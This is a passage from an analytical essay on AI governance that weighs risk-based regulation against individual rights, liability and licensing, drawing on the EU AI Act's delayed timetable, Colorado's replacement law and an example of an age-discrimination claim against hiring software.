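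Both complaints can be true, because they concern different parts of the Act. Ebers objects mainly to how legislators sorted systems into tiers, largely by political judgment. Kaminski and Selbst object to what happens inside the high-risk tier, where a provider estimates the risks to people's rights and reduces them to an acceptable level. Hiring software falls in that tier because hiring matters, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular program discriminates. Its provider can then treat discrimination as something to reduce to a tolerable level. Kaminski had also criticized the tiers in the draft, calling them "probably too sharp".

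But their remedies conflict. If the Commission had to measure a system's harms and subtract its benefits before listing it, the Act would move toward the American quantitative model, and harms to dignity or privacy would probably count for less. Ebers's approach seems better suited to questions with available evidence, such as whether a medical device gives accurate results. For surveillance, a crude list drawn up by elected politicians may be better, because nobody has to quantify the harm first.

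### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, in favour of postponing them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties, including the fundamental rights impact assessment, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products. In general, providers can keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date without meeting the duties, as long as they don't significantly change its design.

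The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. This supports Kaminski and Selbst's warning about how much the Act depends on how it is implemented. They had worried that weak standards would strip the law of its substance, but unfinished standards were enough to delay its central duties.

Kaminski and Selbst also warned that amendments might gut the Act, but that has not happened so far. Lawmakers kept the tiers and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. An earlier proposal would have abolished registration for providers that opt out of the high-risk tier, but lawmakers only simplified it. However, they also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and into its own safety law, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and softened the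 duty to improve employees' understanding of AI.

The Act's original bans, its least light-touch tool, have applied since February 2025. Its duties for general-purpose models, which were missing from the draft that Kaminski analysed, have applied since August 2025. The self-assessment at the centre of her criticism is law, but companies do not have to do it yet. The Act therefore shows what lawmakers chose, but there is not yet much evidence from the EU of how light-touch regulation works.

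In the United States, the federal framework is still voluntary. As of August 2026, the current version was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency was revising. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction is a political decision about which harms organisations should look for, but it will reach them as technical guidance, so Kaminski's objection to policy choices that look technical applies here.

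NIST has also continued to promote enterprise risk management in general. Its October bulletin, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), announced draft guidance on fitting technology risks, including those of "super intelligence", into an organisation's overall list of risks. The draft encourages organisations to express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. An account that used only those terms would count a program's wrongful refusal of a loan only as far as the mistake hurt the lender, although the AI framework itself does cover harm to people. This fits Kaminski's claim well, since the same model has survived a change of administration.

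Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The law firm Constangy, in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, describes the law as the first comprehensive state law on the subject. It would have required organisations that used AI for important decisions to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments, and it named NIST's framework as one model to follow. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April 2026. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government.

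The replacement drops the risk management duties and focuses on the individual. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organisations must tell people when they use a covered system, and explain its role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The state attorney general enforces the law, and until 2030 must give companies 60 days to correct fixable violations. The rules apply from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them.

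Kaminski thought it highly unlikely that lawmakers would abandon AI risk regulation entirely. Colorado's new law is light-touch, but it is hardly risk regulation, because it omits the assessment and mitigation that her five texts had in common. It replaces risk regulation with individual rights, which Kaminski had suggested as an addition. One state's decision does not refute her, but it shows that the convergence on risk regulation can reverse.

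## Would individual rights, liability or licensing do better?

Colorado replaced risk management with individual rights. Kaminski would prefer both, along with several other tools that most AI laws leave out. In the Lawfare paper, she says that she has no single solution and that readers will probably find this unsatisfying. She instead proposes a set of repairs for different gaps.

### What Kaminski would add

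Testing a system for bias is beside the point if it doesn't do what its makers claim. Kaminski suggests banning some of this "snake oil", and also suggests a softer rule that would require developers and users to show that a system relies on accepted methods and sound research. Software marketed as able to read personality from a face would probably fail, so the rule would work like a ban without a legislature having to name each product.

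Licensing would stop companies from approving their own systems. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", an agency that would approve them before wide release. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale later proposed "unlawfulness by default", which would make certain systems illegal until the developer showed they were not harmful. Their proposal allows some self-certification, but the developer would be accountable for it. A smaller step would be to have outsiders do the assessments that companies now do themselves.

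Conditional licences address a different problem, that people use systems in ways the developer never tested. A police officer may trust a face match without knowing how often the software is wrong. A licence could require users to be trained first, or forbid them to use a tool for a purpose it wasn't built for. If a system turned out to do harm, the regulator could withdraw it by revoking the licence. Somebody would have to keep monitoring the system, so Kaminski adds that regulators who rely on companies to report their own failures would need to make spot checks.

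Kaminski borrows from Farber's work on uncertainty to address dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Without needing a forecast, a company would describe several worst cases, reject any plan that fell below a minimum safety standard, and look for a plan that still worked when things went badly.

Kaminski would also move some decisions about what counts as harm out of companies and into public rulemaking. Washington State's bill would have required a state official to define "systemic discrimination" by regulation, after consulting the groups affected. People would still disagree about the definition, but they could see it and object to it.

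These proposals all fit within risk regulation as the law review article defines it. The other two, rights to contest decisions and a working route to court, fit less easily because they depend on the person who was harmed. Lawsuits would be a backstop when regulators miss something, and would restore the feedback from court cases. Kaminski notes that a law could also compensate people without lawsuits. One writer has suggested this for self-driving cars, on the model of the American fund for vaccine injuries.

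### Two meanings of "rights-based"

People call two kinds of regulation "rights-based". One gives individuals rights they can invoke, such as asking for an explanation. The other gives companies duties that apply whatever the level of risk. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, describe the second kind, in which the same rules apply to everyone and a company either provides the required protection or fails to.

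The GDPR contains both duties that apply whether or not anyone complains and rights that individuals have to invoke. A company needs a legal ground for handling personal data even if the handling is harmless, while the right to contest an automated decision has no effect until somebody uses it. The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, however, protects people who have never heard of it without giving them a claim of their own.

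The distinction matters for Kaminski's objection about averages. A duty that applies whatever the level of risk prevents a company from trading a serious harm to a few people against a small gain for many, while a right to contest gives those few people only a chance to object. But rights-based and risk-based regulation are not fully distinct. Mulligan and Bamberger acknowledge in a footnote that the GDPR could also be read as a list of activities that lawmakers had already judged high-risk.

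### Kaminski's earlier case for combining them

Before she turned to risk regulation, Kaminski had argued for combining individual rights with oversight of whole systems. In *Binary Governance* (2019), she separated three worries about automated decisions: they may be wrong or biased, they may treat a person as an object with no chance to be heard, and they may rest on reasons that nobody has had to justify. Oversight of the whole system is good at finding errors and bias, but it does much less for someone who wants to know why a bank turned her down and to challenge the decision.

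Kaminski proposed combining individual rights with systemic oversight, so that each would support the other. Regulators who work closely with companies risk capture, and people who can demand explanations act as a check on both regulators and companies. Audits, in turn, can find patterns that no single complaint would expose. She thought the GDPR roughly combined the two approaches, but that too much of its oversight happened out of public view.

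Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, developed one of these rights in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They based it on due process, the principle that a person should have a chance to answer before or after an authority decides against her. They also looked at how existing dispute systems work. Under American credit card law, for example, a customer who disputes a charge in time can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company has to meet fixed deadlines. A right to "contest" doesn't by itself settle such details, so Kaminski and Urban distinguished systems with precise rules from those with loose standards, and systems that only provide a procedure from those that also define what the person is entitled to.

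### One rejected applicant

Suppose a retailer in Germany buys software to score job applicants. A 52-year-old woman applies to manage a shop and receives a rejection four minutes later. She suspects that the software gives older applicants lower scores.

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids organisations to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people solely by automated means. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the employer relies on a contract or on consent, she can still ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the result. If the employer refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority for free. Kaminski and Selbst explain that if the authority's answer doesn't satisfy her, she can sue it in a national court, which can refer questions to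 the EU's highest court.

The word "solely" weakens Article 22, because the retailer can say that a recruiter looked at the list. The EU's highest court made that argument harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. But the applicant has to find out how strongly the retailer drew on the score, and the retailer holds the evidence. Article 22 also doesn't say how the human reviewer should judge her case. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, it is a loose standard that mostly provides a procedure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it.

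She may do better by asking for information. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the same court ruled in her favour. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

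Article 86 of the AI Act would help if a recruiter took part in the decision, because it covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. The applicant could ask the employer to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Kaminski and Selbst trace this right to the EU's data protection regulators, who had criticized the draft for ignoring the people whom AI systems affect. But the right is only to an explanation, so the employer does not have to reconsider. Under Article 85, anyone who thinks somebody has broken the Act can complain to the authority that supervises products. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the applicant to a remedy.

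Neither article is much use to her in December 2026. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. But the high-risk duties she would accuse the retailer or vendor of breaking do not apply to hiring software until December 2027, and neither does the employer's duty to tell applicants that it uses such software. Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. It is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so she could argue that it does, but the retailer could answer that it depends on a category whose rules are not yet in effect. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duty to disclose AI interactions took effect on time in August, so she should at least learn if a chatbot interviewed her.

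**Discrimination law** is an older route and probably a better one. EU law forbids age discrimination in hiring, and if an applicant can show facts that suggest it, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. But those facts are hard to get. In 2006 Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice to a German company for a software developer job. It rejected her both times without an interview or any reasons. The EU's highest court held in 2012 that she had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else, but that its refusal to tell her anything could count as evidence against it. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, a 2026 article in the Arizona State Law Journal, points out that this gives employers a reason to keep good records of what their AI systems do.

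If she gets that far, the retailer may argue that the software is a proportionate way to find the best candidates. Saving money would not be a sufficient defence. Herbosch also describes an unsolved problem with proof. A developer can try to treat similar individuals alike, or to give different groups similar results, but in many cases no program can do both. Neither the AI Act nor discrimination law clearly specifies which to choose. Under German law she also normally has only two months to make her claim, and if she would not have got the job anyway, she can win at most three months' pay for the indignity.

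**Product liability.** The EU's new Product Liability Directive would let her sue the vendor only if the rejection caused her a medically recognised psychological injury. The directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not count by themselves. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence and to presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

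In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases like hers. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI recruitment as an example. It announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. Some EU countries may have helpful rules of their own, but the applicant's best chances under EU law come from data protection and discrimination law, neither of which is specific to AI.

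### Rights that few people use

The German applicant's rejection after four minutes gave her a reason to be suspicious, which most applicants don't have. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation. They called the belief that such a right would solve the problem a "transparency fallacy". An explanation of one decision may also hide an important pattern across many decisions. The applicant could learn that the software gave her low marks for "recent retail experience", which sounds reasonable, and never discover that it gave nearly everyone over 50 the same low marks.

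This is the most serious objection to Kaminski's alternatives, and the applicant's case supports most of it. The best answer is that a few determined people can win rulings that help everybody else. The Austrian woman's dispute concerned €10 a month, but the ruling now binds companies across the EU. Organisations can also act for people who don't know that they have a claim. In 2008 the EU's highest court considered a Belgian company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants to install doors, because customers objected. A public equality body sued although no rejected applicant had come forward, and the court held that there could still be discrimination. Such cases are harder when the policy is hidden in software, so organisations would still need audits to find out whom to sue. Edwards and Veale also preferred tools such as impact assessments and certification,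 so their argument is mainly against relying on individual rights alone, and Kaminski agrees with them about that.

In the United States, people may be unable to sue in federal court even when they know about the problem and a statute gives them a right. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report listed him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people with the same kind of alert. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties could claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 also had misleading files, but nobody outside the company had seen them.

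For AI, this could exclude many people, including anyone with a false score that no employer or lender has yet requested. A rejected applicant is harder to exclude, because someone has used the score against her. Derek Mobley said he had failed to get more than a hundred jobs he applied for through Workday's software, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination case. State courts can also hear some claims that federal courts turn away, and agencies can still enforce the law. But the 6,332 would still depend on a regulator, which is a good argument for keeping risk regulation alongside lawsuits.

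### Are European rights really about rights?

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that the rights in the GDPR and the AI Act are mainly tools for managing risk and keeping a union of rival states stable. Most scholars instead describe European technology law as a defence of fundamental rights. Mei and Sag support their view with a history running from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to the EU's budget rules, and with comparisons between Europe and the United States in five areas of law. They object that people treat European rules as morally superior when supporters ought to show that the rules work, though they do not claim that the American approach is better. If they are right, adding European-style rights to risk regulation may only produce more risk regulation.

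Kaminski would accept part of this, and Mei and Sag cite her for a similar observation about European AI law. The AI Act allows companies to reduce risks to people's rights to an acceptable level, which is an odd way to treat a right. But lawmakers' reasons for creating a right don't determine what a person can do with it. The Austrian woman could enforce hers whether the EU had cared about her dignity or about the stability of its market. The long history also explains little about particular provisions. Article 86, for example, has a much more immediate cause, the data protection regulators' complaint about the draft. Mei and Sag make a stronger argument when they say that other countries should not copy these rights without evidence that they help.

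### Refusing to choose

Mulligan and Bamberger think the argument between risks and rights is misdirected. They agree with Kaminski that managing risk can let companies make public decisions in private. But they also see problems with starting from rights, because rights conflict and somebody has to decide which ones a system should favour. They would give that job mainly to existing agencies that know a particular field, help those agencies hire technical staff, and involve the public throughout a system's life. For example, the US Census Bureau wanted to protect people's privacy by adding statistical noise to its figures, which makes them less accurate. It published sample data so that census users could see how different settings would affect their work.

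They also warn about licensing. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that he supported a new agency to license powerful AI, and several senators liked the idea. Mulligan and Bamberger expect that a few very rich companies would soon capture such an agency, because the companies would have its full attention and similar interests. It would also know little about hiring or medicine. These are strong arguments against one regulator for all AI, but weaker ones against licences. The Food and Drug Administration, which already reviews AI in medical devices, is the kind of specialised agency that Mulligan and Bamberger favour. Hiring software has no such agency in the United States, and its effects depend partly on who applies and how each employer uses the scores, so a review before sale would establish less about how it will perform than it does for a drug.

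Mulligan and Bamberger draw their examples from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan worked as a senior technology official. One is a 2024 White House policy that required federal agencies to assess and test AI that affected people's rights or safety, and in many cases to let people appeal. Agencies that could not comply generally had to stop using the system. The policy combined risk management, individual rights and a real possibility that a system would be withdrawn. The Trump administration replaced it in 2025, but kept impact assessments and appeals for what it calls "high-impact" AI. The combination seems politically possible, at least for the government's own systems, though neither version covers private employers.

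Herbosch rejects the choice between protecting people and encouraging innovation, but his conclusions also bear on whether the alternatives to risk regulation would do better. He finds that the AI Act's requirements go further than liability and discrimination law in some places and not far enough in others, and that a company can comply with the Act and still discriminate. He would start from existing law and add cheap procedural duties that help people use it. He cites Illinois, which requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, so that a rejected applicant knows there is something to challenge. He also considers record-keeping one of the most valuable parts of the AI Act. Herbosch does not measure the costs or benefits of these duties, and they would do little about harms such as surveillance that existing law barely covers. But they would have helped the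 German applicant more than either of the AI Act's individual rights, because she would have known about the software and there would have been evidence of how it scored her. For hiring systems, though, the EU has postponed those duties too.
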